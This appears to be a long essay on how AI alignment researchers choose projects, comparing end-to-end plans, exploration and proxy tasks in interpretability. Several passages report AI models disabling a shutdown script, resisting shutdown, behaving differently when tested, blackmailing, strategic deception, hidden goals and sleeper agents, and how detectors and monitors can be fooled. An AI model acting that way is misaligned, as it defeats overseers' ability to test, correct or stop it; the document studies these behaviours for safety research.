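| Train AI systems to be truthful | People could ask a system whether it is plotting against them | Nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at truth, or at anything else, through the turn |
| Train a second system to report what the first one knows | People could catch deception early | The first system's new concepts may become unreadable just when this matters most |
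| Divide the work among narrow AI services | No single system would have dangerous goals | The services will either be too weak or contain the whole problem |
| Find a format for concepts that all minds share | People could read an AI system's concepts and choose its goals | This addresses the hard part, but probably won't work |
| Develop better interpretability tools | People could understand what a system is thinking | Worth doing, but unlikely to solve the hard part |

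The verdicts show why somebody might want a researcher to write out her whole route. Several of the proposals look different but share the assumption that a system gains most of its abilities gradually through training. A researcher working on one of them might never notice this assumption if she only asked whether her next experiment would work. Soares warns that he wrote his arguments as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and that he may have misunderstood their proposals.

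But the verdicts also depend heavily on his belief in the turn. Suppose one project has a 30 per cent chance of success if abilities grow gradually and none if there is a turn, while another has a 2 per cent chance if there is a turn and none otherwise. If success would be equally valuable in both cases, the second project is better only if the chance of a turn is above 94 per cent. If other people would solve nine tenths of the problem anyway without a turn, that threshold falls to 60 per cent. So a researcher who reasons correctly from the goal to her project can still choose badly if she is wrong about one of these numbers.

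Christiano's research group proposed getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, but Soares thinks this proposal assumes the hard problem away. So Christiano and Soares, whom Shlegeris held up as careful backward reasoners, disagreed about whether this route was promising. Their disagreement is a problem for the third premise, because reasoning backward helped each of them find projects that fit his own view of AI but couldn't show which view was correct.

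Soares does not apply the requirement strictly either. He says that solving his hard problem is necessary but not sufficient, and he supports work on a variety of other real problems. For interpretability to solve the hard problem, the tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the system would have to be unusually easy to steer, and people would have to understand it well enough to steer it. Soares is sceptical about all three, but still wants people to put more effort into interpretability because better tools could make some other plan more effective.

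### How Wentworth's plan has fared

Wentworth has published a plan and updated it almost every year, so we can see how much an end-to-end story helped one researcher over time. The first two steps in the original 2021 version of *The Plan* were to resolve confusions about agency and to build an AI system that learns human values. The third was an ellipsis and the fourth was "profit". He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, although he expected human-level AI in about 10 to 15 years.

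He put theory first because he thought people didn't understand alignment well enough to recognise an improvement. Engineers who keep extending the range of their gliders make measurable progress but will never reach the moon that way. He still expected engineering to matter, since failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. If human-level AI were only 18 to 24 months away, he would put something together from whatever people understood by then.

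Most of Wentworth's own work is about abstraction. In a box of gas, collisions quickly make the motion of individual molecules unpredictable, and after a short time little is useful for prediction except the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Those terms would be a good way for a person, an alien or an AI system to describe the gas. Wentworth suspects that many other concepts are natural in this sense. If he understood which ones and why, he could look for them inside a neural network, and perhaps find out whether its concept of a tree, or of human values, matches ours.

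Wentworth doesn't try to carry out the plan step by step. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he contrasts a student who wants to become a doctor with an inventor in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. The student can work through a known series of steps. Because the inventor doesn't know the steps, Wentworth would advise her to imagine many possible routes and work on whatever is holding up most of them, such as the lack of good ways to measure electric fields inside a material. He calls these problems "robust bottlenecks".

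The history of the transistor fits this advice fairly well, because the group at Bell Labs always knew what it wanted to build but changed its route. William Shockley's first design for a semiconductor amplifier failed in 1945. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the semiconductor were blocking the electric field the design relied on, so the group began to study surfaces. In December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain built a working amplifier quite different from Shockley's design.

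Having several rough routes that all run into the same problem is a weaker requirement than having a single end-to-end story. A researcher's work can then keep its value if one route collapses, like the part in the previous section that three plans could use. Wentworth's own work is an example. In 2022, he became less sure that AI systems should aim at human values straight away and more interested in having them accept correction. He reported in his update that year that his day-to-day research didn't change at all, because both targets required the same understanding of abstraction.

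A sceptic could answer that if the plan's destination can change without affecting the work, the plan has little influence on which work is chosen. As evidence that abstraction is a bottleneck, Wentworth notes that Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, converged on much the same problem from different directions. This is some evidence, but the three knew each other's work, so it is weaker than three independent discoveries would be.

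His forecasts have done less well than his choice of problem:

| Forecast | Later report |
|---|---|
| 2021: efficient methods for finding abstractions in simulated worlds would be ready in the first half of 2022 | This "basically didn't happen", although a related experiment on an image generator worked well |
| 2021: the field would agree on its main questions and methods within about five years | At the end of 2024, he called this hope basically dead |
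| 2022: a 40 per cent chance that the field would mainly work on decoding neural networks' internal language within one to two years | At the end of 2024, he thought most of the field was working on easy problems instead |

Missing a forecast that was given a 40 per cent chance is no embarrassment, and theoretical work often takes longer than people hope. He has also made some progress on the mathematics, and by the end of 2023 he had a theory of "natural latents", which are pieces of information repeated across many parts of a system. For example, every large enough region of a gas carries information about the gas's temperature. Earlier versions of the theory broke down when a description was only approximately right, but the 2024 update reports that this version largely avoids that problem.

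The 2025 update leaves the plan mostly unchanged but says the next advance is unknown and the search for it is very exploratory. A commenter doubted that natural latents were much progress and thought Wentworth had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory. Wentworth has one of the field's best-known plans, yet he still spends much of his time exploring. The plan helped him stay on one subject for years, but he couldn't work out from it what to try next.

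### Examples from mathematics

Critics of the requirement often point to mathematics, where people have solved hard problems with ideas that nobody developed for the purpose. One critic, who had done research in mathematics, gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. A proof would show mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are spread out. The critic thought that working only on ideas with an end-to-end story for how they would lead to a proof would be a very bad strategy, especially for somebody junior.

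The critic cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who advises people against fixing on one famous problem too early. Another participant replied that Tao was mostly talking about careers and the naivety of beginners. But Tao also stresses that beginners need to learn the tools first, which is relevant to how to solve problems. Shlegeris said that if he wanted to prove the hypothesis, he would try an odd plan suited to his own strengths and to what the field had overlooked. He didn't think this mattered much for AI safety, where he saw less competition and easier mathematics.

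#### Squaring the circle

The critic's other example was the ancient problem of using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. The critic argued that if mathematicians had insisted on a route to the answer, they might have kept drawing lines and circles and never developed modern number theory.

The history mostly supports this. Greek geometers were working on the problem in the fifth century BC, and Ferdinand von Lindemann settled it in 1882, about 2,300 years later. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square would need sides of length √π. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel showed that a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that are algebraic, meaning that they solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Lindemann proved that if a is algebraic and not zero, then e^a is not algebraic. Since

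e^(iπ) = −1

and −1 is algebraic, iπ can't be. It follows that π and √π aren't algebraic either, so the construction is impossible.

Lindemann needed algebra, calculus and complex numbers, which were all developed for purposes other than squaring the circle. The Greeks were also looking for a construction that doesn't exist, so they could never have reached a solution by reasoning backward from it. But the last part of the work had a clear target, because mathematicians knew after 1837 that they could rule out the construction by showing that π isn't algebraic. Lindemann showed this by extending Charles Hermite's 1873 proof that e isn't algebraic.

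#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Both sides cite Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Fermat claimed it around 1637. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles then spent about seven years proving enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem. A defender of the requirement argued that this supports it, since Wiles saw a route to the theorem and followed it.

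The critic answered that other mathematicians regarded Wiles's approach as unusual, and that it wouldn't have worked if he had started as an undergraduate or lived fifty years earlier. This seems right. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had developed the conjecture in the 1950s without Fermat in mind. Wiles had been fascinated by the theorem since childhood but set it aside as a doctoral student in the 1970s to work on elliptic curves, which he later needed for the proof. After he announced a proof in 1993, somebody found a gap in it. He closed the gap the following year, with help from Richard Taylor, by returning to a method he had given up on.

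The critic also suggested that nineteenth-century attempts to prove the theorem helped create algebraic number theory, so people had alternated between attacking the problem directly and building tools. The best-known example is Ernst Kummer, who used what he called ideal numbers to prove the theorem for many values of n. Historians have since argued that Kummer was mainly interested in another problem in number theory, which weakens the example.

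#### Young problems

Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis directly for over 160 years, so the obvious approaches have probably failed. Shlegeris's defenders replied that AI alignment is young, and that the first people to consider the Riemann hypothesis were probably right to try it directly. The critic called this a good point and gave a supporting example. In 1949, André Weil made several conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems, and suggested what kind of theory would prove them. Alexander Grothendieck and others built such a theory, and Pierre Deligne completed the proof about 25 years later. The theory has since become useful throughout mathematics, so working toward one goal can also produce general tools.

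Grothendieck had expected the last step to come from a set of harder conjectures, but Deligne found a way to do without them. Anyone who had worked on those conjectures only as a step in Grothendieck's plan would have been disappointed.

A problem's newness is a reason to attack it directly, but this reason weakens as more attempts fail. People have made many more attempts at alignment since 2020, although they can also now study much more capable AI systems, which gives them new direct approaches to try.

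These examples are famous problems that mathematicians eventually solved, which makes them a poor sample of research. Mathematicians also have two advantages that AI safety researchers lack. Other people can check a finished proof, so a useful tool gets noticed even if its inventor had no purpose in mind for it. Mathematicians can also wait, since taking 2,300 years to settle whether the circle could be squared harmed nobody. If dangerous AI systems may arrive within ten years, even the 25 years it took to prove Weil's conjectures would be too long.

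### Planners and Hayekians

People disagree in the same way about improving the world in general. In *Can we intentionally improve the world?*, the writer Julia Galef calls the two sides Planners and Hayekians. Planners look for the most important problems and work out how to make progress on them. They can point to the vaccination campaigns that wiped out polio in whole countries, or to the Rockefeller Foundation's work on wheat.

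Hayekians are named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no single firm can foresee much, so an economy innovates more when many firms try different things. As Galef describes their reasoning, it's very hard to predict how a plan will affect the world, and most plans to improve it have failed. Most improvements came from luck and from people pursuing their own ends. If everyone took on only projects they could justify, they would miss some of the best ones, which don't look valuable given current beliefs. Hayekians conclude that people should work on what interests them and watch for chances to do good with it.

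The weakest step is the one about failed plans, because most projects without a plan fail too. A fair comparison would require counting the failures on both sides, and people rarely record the failures of projects that had no stated aim. The step about missed projects is stronger. Suppose 100 researchers all follow one plan that has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Together they have at most a 30 per cent chance of success. If they instead work on 100 unrelated ideas with a 1 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

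This objection is weaker against Shlegeris's version of the requirement than against a stricter one. If each researcher has to persuade only herself, 100 researchers can have 100 different stories. That variety disappears only if everyone has to satisfy the same funder or follow the same plan. If thinking about the goal raised each researcher's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be 87 per cent.

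A Hayekian economy also needs a way to find out which experiments worked. Firms learn this from their customers, because a product that nobody wants loses money. AI safety has nothing comparable, so a valuable result could go unnoticed. If people recognised only half of the successes among the 100 unrelated ideas, the chance of a recognised success would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. Hayekians therefore need somebody to go through the results of exploratory work and work out what each is good for, even if the original researchers never do.

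Galef finds both approaches at Bell Labs. The telephone company AT&T funded it to produce useful inventions, but its researchers had unusual freedom to follow their interests and didn't have to justify their work by short-term results. This suggests that an organisation can have a goal without requiring a route to it from every project. It probably helped that AT&T could tell whether a new amplifier was better than the old one.

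### Curiosity as a guide

Researchers in agent foundations have their own reason to be wary of the requirement. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski ended their 2018 series on embedded agency with a defence of curiosity. They care about AI risk and say that curiosity isn't ultimately why they chose their problems, but they don't try to connect each puzzle directly to a particular way that AI could go wrong. They think that people lack the right basic concepts for understanding agents, and that anyone who builds powerful AI systems with confused concepts will be in a bad position.

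They think curiosity has a practical advantage. A curious researcher is drawn to whatever confuses her, so she keeps rechecking her assumptions. A researcher who needs her work to be useful is more tempted to rely on shaky assumptions, because they let her explain how it will help. The mathematician might assume, for example, that future AI systems will resemble her idealised agent, because her theorem wouldn't matter otherwise.

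A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* found much of the essay insightful, but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if these are well developed, without directly trying to solve the alignment problem. The reviewer also thought it somewhat counterproductive to treat alignment as a field with one big problem to solve, rather than as a science that aims at deep understanding.

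This answers the fourth premise by offering good taste in place of tested rules of thumb, but nobody has tested the taste either. Mathematicians can develop taste by finding out which hunches lead to proofs, and engineers by seeing which devices work. They learn which questions are fruitful, but not which answers would make advanced AI safer. An end-to-end story has the same weakness, since nobody has checked whether researchers who have one lower the risk more than those who don't. The lack of tested rules of thumb is therefore a reason to doubt both methods, and a rather weak reason to prefer stories.

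### Are ideas or people scarce?

Perez's main rule of thumb is to try things quickly. He thinks people have discussed many areas of alignment for years without turning them into experiments. In one project, he wanted language models to learn from written comments on their answers as well as from ratings. He spent a day or two testing whether a model could use such comments at all, and the good results justified developing a training method around them. He also tells his collaborators to play with every new generation of models, because each one brings easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make.

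He doesn't recommend this for everything, because experiments can't answer conceptual questions, such as what a convincing demonstration of a dangerous failure would look like. His colleague Evan Hubinger once spent a week just thinking about that question. This helped lead them to their work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that standard safety training failed to remove.

In response to the interview, Wentworth said he would not hold Perez up as an example of choosing good projects. He summarised Perez's method as doing what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He expected it to produce publications that people discuss but that have almost no counterfactual impact, because somebody else would probably have done something similar and the results are unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

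Perez accepted that his approach is controversial among alignment researchers, and said that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He also works backward from goals, as he did with sleeper agents. But he thinks too few people are carrying out some fairly promising agendas, and that one person who works quickly and well can sometimes double the amount of good work on an agenda. He agrees that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already have too many people. He suspected that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to execute them.

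In a simple model, the value of a new agenda depends on whether the field is short of agendas or researchers. Suppose each good agenda can usefully employ ten people, and the field has 30 researchers. If there are five good agendas, 20 places are empty, so another researcher would add a full year of useful work each year, while a sixth agenda would only add more empty places. If there are only two good agendas, ten researchers have nothing useful to do, so another researcher would add nothing, while a third agenda would give all ten useful work.

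Suppose a year of searching has a 5 per cent chance of finding that third agenda. The search would then produce, on average, half a year of useful work for every year the agenda lasts. If the agenda lasts four years, the search would produce two years of useful work, twice as much as filling an empty place for a year.

A shortage of people counts against only one of Wentworth's two objections, that somebody else would have done the work. That objection assumes the places on an agenda are full. If a good agenda has empty places, nobody else is about to do the work, and a researcher who fills one can have a large counterfactual impact. His other objection, that the results won't change anything, could be true even if every place were empty, since filling a place on a useless agenda achieves nothing.

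A funder could partly check the first claim by collecting project ideas that Perez and others like him wrote down but never pursued, then counting how many other people had carried out two years later. If others had done nearly all of them, people are replaceable and the counterfactual share is low, whereas a result of one in five would mean that too few people were available to carry out ideas. The second claim is much harder to check because it depends on which agendas would make advanced AI safe.

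The balance may also have shifted since the interview. In the summer 2026 experiments, AI agents were good at improving methods for problems people had already defined, but much worse at judging which approach to an open question was worth pursuing. If companies can fill the empty places with agents at a few dollars an hour, good agendas become scarcer than people to carry them out, and Wentworth's emphasis on choosing the problem makes more sense than it did in 2024. People may still be scarce for the parts of an agenda that require someone to check the agents' results.

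### When a researcher needs a route

Project length is probably the easiest consideration to apply. Suppose it takes two weeks to work out how a project would lead to safe AI, and there is a 30 per cent chance of discovering that it wouldn't. For a theorem that would take three years to prove, this saves an average of about 47 weeks of wasted work. For a two-day test of whether a language model behaves differently when somebody is watching, it saves about half a day, so the researcher should just run the test.

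Other conditions depend on what people know about the problem:

| Question | A route matters more if | Exploring works better if |
|---|---|---|
| Does anybody know where the difficulty lies? | There is good evidence about it | Experts start from incompatible views of AI |
| Have people tried the direct approaches? | Plausible ones remain untried | They have failed for years |
| Would anyone recognise a useful result? | Only somebody who had the goal in mind | Most people in the field |
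| Are the tools ready? | Most of them exist | People lack the basic concepts |
| What is the field short of? | Good agendas | People to carry out good agendas |

These conditions can conflict. Agent foundations lacks basic concepts, which favours exploring. But projects there take years, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a result is useful, so a researcher who explores without any route could waste most of her career. Wentworth's version of the requirement suits this case best. The mathematician could describe two or three ways to make AI safe, show that each gets stuck because nobody knows what it means for an AI to accept correction, and then follow her curiosity within that problem.

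The detector is different because the researcher can test it within weeks on models with planted goals, and several safety plans could use it. She can start without knowing how the rest of those plans would work, but she does need to know that a company could run the detector on its own models. If it can't, no test result would make the project worth continuing.

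## Intermediate goals and proxy tasks

A researcher building a detector for undisclosed goals in AI systems may be unable to explain every step from her detector to safe AI. She can still name an intermediate goal that would help under many plans, such as finding undisclosed goals in the powerful AI systems of five years from now. Those systems don't exist yet, so she can't measure how close she is. She therefore needs a proxy task that she can measure today and that should track progress towards the intermediate goal. For example, she could test whether the detector finds a goal that a colleague has planted in an existing model.

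Google DeepMind's interpretability team had long hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, which means working out completely how they compute their answers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced that they had dropped this aim. They now look for problems that people need to solve for AGI to go well, and choose the ones that suit their skills.

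### From a theory of change to a measurable task

In what Nanda and colleagues call a focused project, the researcher starts with a theory of change. She picks an intermediate goal from it, which they call a "North Star", and then a proxy task that she can carry out on current models. She tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops a new method only if those fail. Two of their examples look like this:

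| Step | Models that recognise tests | Misleading training data |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Developers need to know how well aligned future models are | Developers need more control over what models learn from further training |
| Intermediate goal | Stop models acting differently when somebody tests them | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data |
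| Proxy task | Find a current model that acts differently under test, and suppress this | Train a model on data where every example contains a misleading cue, and stop it learning the cue without changing the data |

The first example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers have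 to check for it.

The second example became a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang kept the same theory of change and proxy task throughout, but went through several datasets and failed methods. One failed idea was to block the training updates that pushed the model towards an unwanted concept. What worked was to remove the concept from the model's activity during training. If h is the list of numbers that describes the activity at some point in the network, and v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the method replaces h with

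h′ = h − (h · v) v

The product h · v measures how strongly the concept is present, so h′ contains none of it. The model then has to learn the task without relying on the concept.

*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, an early version of the work, describes a method that beat the alternatives on two small tasks. In one, the training data contained a misleading link with gender. In the other, the model had to answer the intended multiple-choice question and ignore another. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) then applies the method to a more worrying problem, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts to misbehave in other ways. The paper reports that the method cut this wider misbehaviour by a factor of ten, although the model still learned to write insecure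 code from the same data. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

This is clear success on the proxy task but weaker evidence about the intermediate goal, because the researchers could find and recognise the unwanted concepts in the model. A much more capable model might detect from many subtle hints that it is in training, and researchers might not know which directions to remove.

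### Starting from a setting instead

Nanda and colleagues also recommend exploratory projects, in which curiosity guides the researcher and the proxy task comes at the end. The researcher doesn't need one particular theory of change, but starts in what they call a "robustly useful setting", where interesting behaviour is likely and understanding it would help under several theories of change. Their examples include models that reason at length before answering and real cases of deception by released models. They leave out very small models and models that researchers have built to misbehave, because the findings may be quirks of those models. They would still support a project on such models if it had a convincing goal and proxy task.

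Some researchers try to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days, they ask themselves what they have found and whether it matters. After two weeks, they look for a proxy task that would show that their insight is real. If they can't find one, they should usually drop the project, though they can allow one extension with its own deadline.

In one such project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model generate the text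 and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Their proxy task was simply a prediction that could have turned out wrong. Nanda and colleagues want such predictions to be about the model's behavior rather than about interpretability tools. For example, they are more convinced by evidence that steering a model with a certain direction increases how often it blackmails people than by evidence that the direction "represents" awareness of being tested.

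### Why the team changed course

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many simpler pieces, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each piece would correspond to something a person could understand. They measured progress by how accurately a few active pieces could reconstruct the original activity, and these scores improved. But nobody knew what greater accuracy meant for safety, or how accurate the reconstruction had to be. Nanda and colleagues think they learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work.

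The team learned much more from tasks. They had expected detectors built from these pieces to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, but they mostly didn't. The pieces also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge, and were no better than the direction from two prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. However, they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team therefore put less effort into sparse autoencoders but did not call them useless.

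Another case convinced the researchers that simple methods are often enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

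Nanda had already lost faith in full reverse-engineering. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team also says that better proxy tasks are now possible because models show behaviour that researchers could once only speculate about, such as awareness of being tested.

These are good reasons to test ideas on tasks, but they come mostly from one team's account of its own projects, without a comparison group. That team's main example also only partly supports its method, because Lindsey's team didn't start with a proxy task. Lindsey's team steered the model towards treating its situation as real use to see what would happen, and the model blackmailed people more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful before that. In another project, his team spent a month or two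 on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to its usual character. Nanda and colleagues attribute this success partly to excellent research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

### When the proxy improves and the goal doesn't

A researcher who works hard to raise a score may end up exploiting flaws in the test. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only a model's explicit statements that it is about to lie. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

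Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model admits 80 of them in its written reasoning. Detector A catches those 80 and no others. Detector B catches 60 of the 80, and 12 of the 20 that the model hides. A scores higher, 80 per cent against 72. But if a future model admits only 5 per cent of its lies, A will catch 5 per cent and B about 61 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues want researchers to guard against this by regularly asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, testing their methods on different data, and replacing the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. Using several proxies should also help, since the improvements that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

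It is less clear whether a real model or an artificial one makes the better proxy. Many current models will reveal a secret if a researcher makes them start their answer with words such as "My secret plan is". One commenter on the post expects this technique to stop working as models become more capable, and suggests testing it on a model trained to expect it. A team member agreed that researchers could use such a model to test a specific prediction about future systems, but he would not use it for open-ended exploration because he doubts that the findings would generalise.

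The researcher with the detector faces this problem. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activity, so a planted goal may be much easier to find than one that arose by accident. Her colleague could remove most of these traces by mixing ordinary text into the training data. In an exercise at Anthropic, researchers had access to a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some of them could find the hidden goal with little more than a well-chosen search. A developer looking for an accidental goal would have no such documents to find.

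### Does understanding lose out?

The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that interpretability work can be judged by what it teaches people about the model or by how much it improves some measure of safety. If researchers try to use both standards, he expects the second to take over, because everyone can see whether a number went up. Interpretability researchers would then do the extra work of looking inside the model, but score worse than people who simply changed the prompt, and would have to drop research that was teaching them something.

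Yogesh's example is a method called NLA, in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its inventors warn that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a description, and that the describing model might report things that aren't there. The method might therefore improve a safety score without reliably explaining what the model is doing. Yogesh would rather researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

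Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer, because a proxy task can measure understanding itself. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can test that claim by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Nanda and colleagues also care less about whether a project's method beats a simpler one when the project's contribution is understanding. But they think most useful interpretability work on today's models contributes methods rather than understanding, since facts about today's models may not hold for future ones. Their approach would therefore still leave less room for projects that produce understanding without improving any method.

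At present, the field's incentives seem to favor the opposite. According to the online *Hitchhiker's Guide* to actionable interpretability, reviewers often dismiss practical work as "merely engineering", and careful comparisons with simple methods such as prompting are rare. Yogesh's worry would become more serious if funders started requiring a better score from every project.

### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

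Another objection came in a comment on the DeepMind post from a researcher whom the replies call Richard, almost certainly Richard Ngo. He thinks it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They might never have started if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The commenter wants more AI safety researchers to try to understand something fundamental about intelligence.

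The objection is strong against requiring a theory of change, but weaker against proxy tasks. Newton could test his theory immediately against the known motions of the planets, without any idea of what engineers would do with it. Darwin's theory also made predictions, though some took far longer than two weeks to check. In 1862, he predicted from the shape of an orchid that Madagascar had a moth with a very long tongue, and naturalists described such a moth in 1903. Both theories would have met a requirement that ideas face some test, though Darwin's might not have survived a strict deadline.

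Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar case with Galileo. Galileo improved the telescope and showed the Venetian senators distant ships, and they doubled his salary for it. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo had long wondered whether the Earth moved and hoped to learn something about it. Bau agreed and revised his account. The revised account is close to DeepMind's advice on exploratory projects, since Galileo used a new instrument where he had good reason to expect something important.

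Understanding can also be useful in unplanned ways. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford points out that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different kind of model. This supports the idea that curiosity leads to useful discoveries. But better designs make AI more capable, not necessarily safer, and another commenter told Ngo that curiosity had driven much of the progress that makes AI dangerous.

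Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave Ngo a more basic reply. He thinks most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that work such as monitoring models' reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and survival. Ngo thinks engineering work may reduce risk even if nobody understands intelligence from first principles, but only if people get lucky, and he thinks much of it could do harm. Shah accepts that any part of the field could do harm but expects the work to reduce risk substantially on average. So they disagree mostly about how often modest improvements help, which the examples of Newton and Darwin can't settle.

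### The defence of ambitious interpretability

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of trying to understand neural networks fully, the aim that the DeepMind team had dropped. He gives two main reasons. First, a deceptive model and an honest one may behave identically, so people may need to see how the models work to tell them apart. Second, future AI will probably look very different from current models, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

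Gao also wants good feedback, but he would measure understanding directly. In one test, researchers replace part of a model's activity with what they would predict from their explanation, then check whether the model performs worse. In another, they disable everything except a proposed circuit, a small set of parts thought to produce some behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones for now. Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious work by what it helps people do.

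Gao's team has made progress in finding smaller circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and people can often understand such a circuit within a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao suspects the technique could be extended to existing models.

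He hopes this work could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which has about 117 million parameters. That is still a long way off. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

One commenter argued that no person could ever understand everything in a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world. If Gao would settle for better answers to particular questions, the commenter didn't see how his aim differed from the pragmatic one. Another commenter argued that the two aims do differ. When developers use an internal signal to choose between models, they also favour models that hide that signal, so pragmatic tools may work only up to a point. A deeper understanding might be harder to fool and could show developers how to fix the cause of a problem. That commenter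 thought reaching it might take ten years and a great deal of AI labour.

### Testing a proxy task

Nanda and colleagues give a simple test for a good proxy task: if the researcher succeeded at it, would she actually believe that she had made progress towards the intermediate goal? She can make this more exact with probabilities. Let g be the chance, before the test, that her detector would work on future systems. If a detector that would work passes with probability a, and one that wouldn't passes with probability b, then

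chance after passing = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

Say g is 20 per cent and a is 80 per cent. The value of the task then depends on how easily a useless detector can pass:

| Chance that a useless detector passes | Chance that hers would work, if it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 10% | 67% | 5% |

A researcher who tests a detector on models with planted goals learns little from its success if a useless detector could also pass by spotting traces of narrow training. She could make this less likely by hiding the goals better, adding models with no hidden goal, and having someone else choose the goals. She should also try a simple alternative, such as asking the model what its goals are. If that finds the goals just as often, the detector's success is no reason to think companies need it.

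### A theorem with no obvious proxy

The mathematician who studies when an idealised agent would let its operators change its goals has a harder time finding a proxy task. Her intermediate goal could be to know how to build AI systems that accept correction.

She could measure progress by solving precisely stated problems, as researchers in agent foundations have done. About ten years ago, someone posted an open problem on logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. János Kramár, now a co-author of the DeepMind post, proposed a counterexample to one method of prediction. He used two advisors whose forecasts for the nth question are 1/2 − 1/(n + 3) and 1/2 + 1/(n + 3), and an opponent who chooses the answers after seeing the method's forecasts. He wanted to show that one advisor's total lead over the method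 could grow without limit. Other mathematicians can check this kind of argument line by line, which gives better feedback than most experiments do.

But a correct proof can't show that the idealised agent resembles real AI. Suppose the mathematician has a 30 per cent chance of proving her theorem, and future AI systems have a 5 per cent chance of being enough like her agent for the theorem to apply. The chance that she ends up with a proven theorem that applies to them is 1.5 per cent before the proof and 5 per cent after it. Proving more theorems about the same agent won't raise that chance above 5 per cent.

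Building a small agent to her specification would be no better, since she would have designed it to accept correction. A good proxy would test whether real agents resemble the ones in her theory. If the theory implied that agents resist correction more when they plan further ahead, she could check whether agents built on current language models behave this way. Finding that they do would be useful evidence, unless simpler explanations predicted the same thing. If the theory implies nothing about existing systems, she has no such test.

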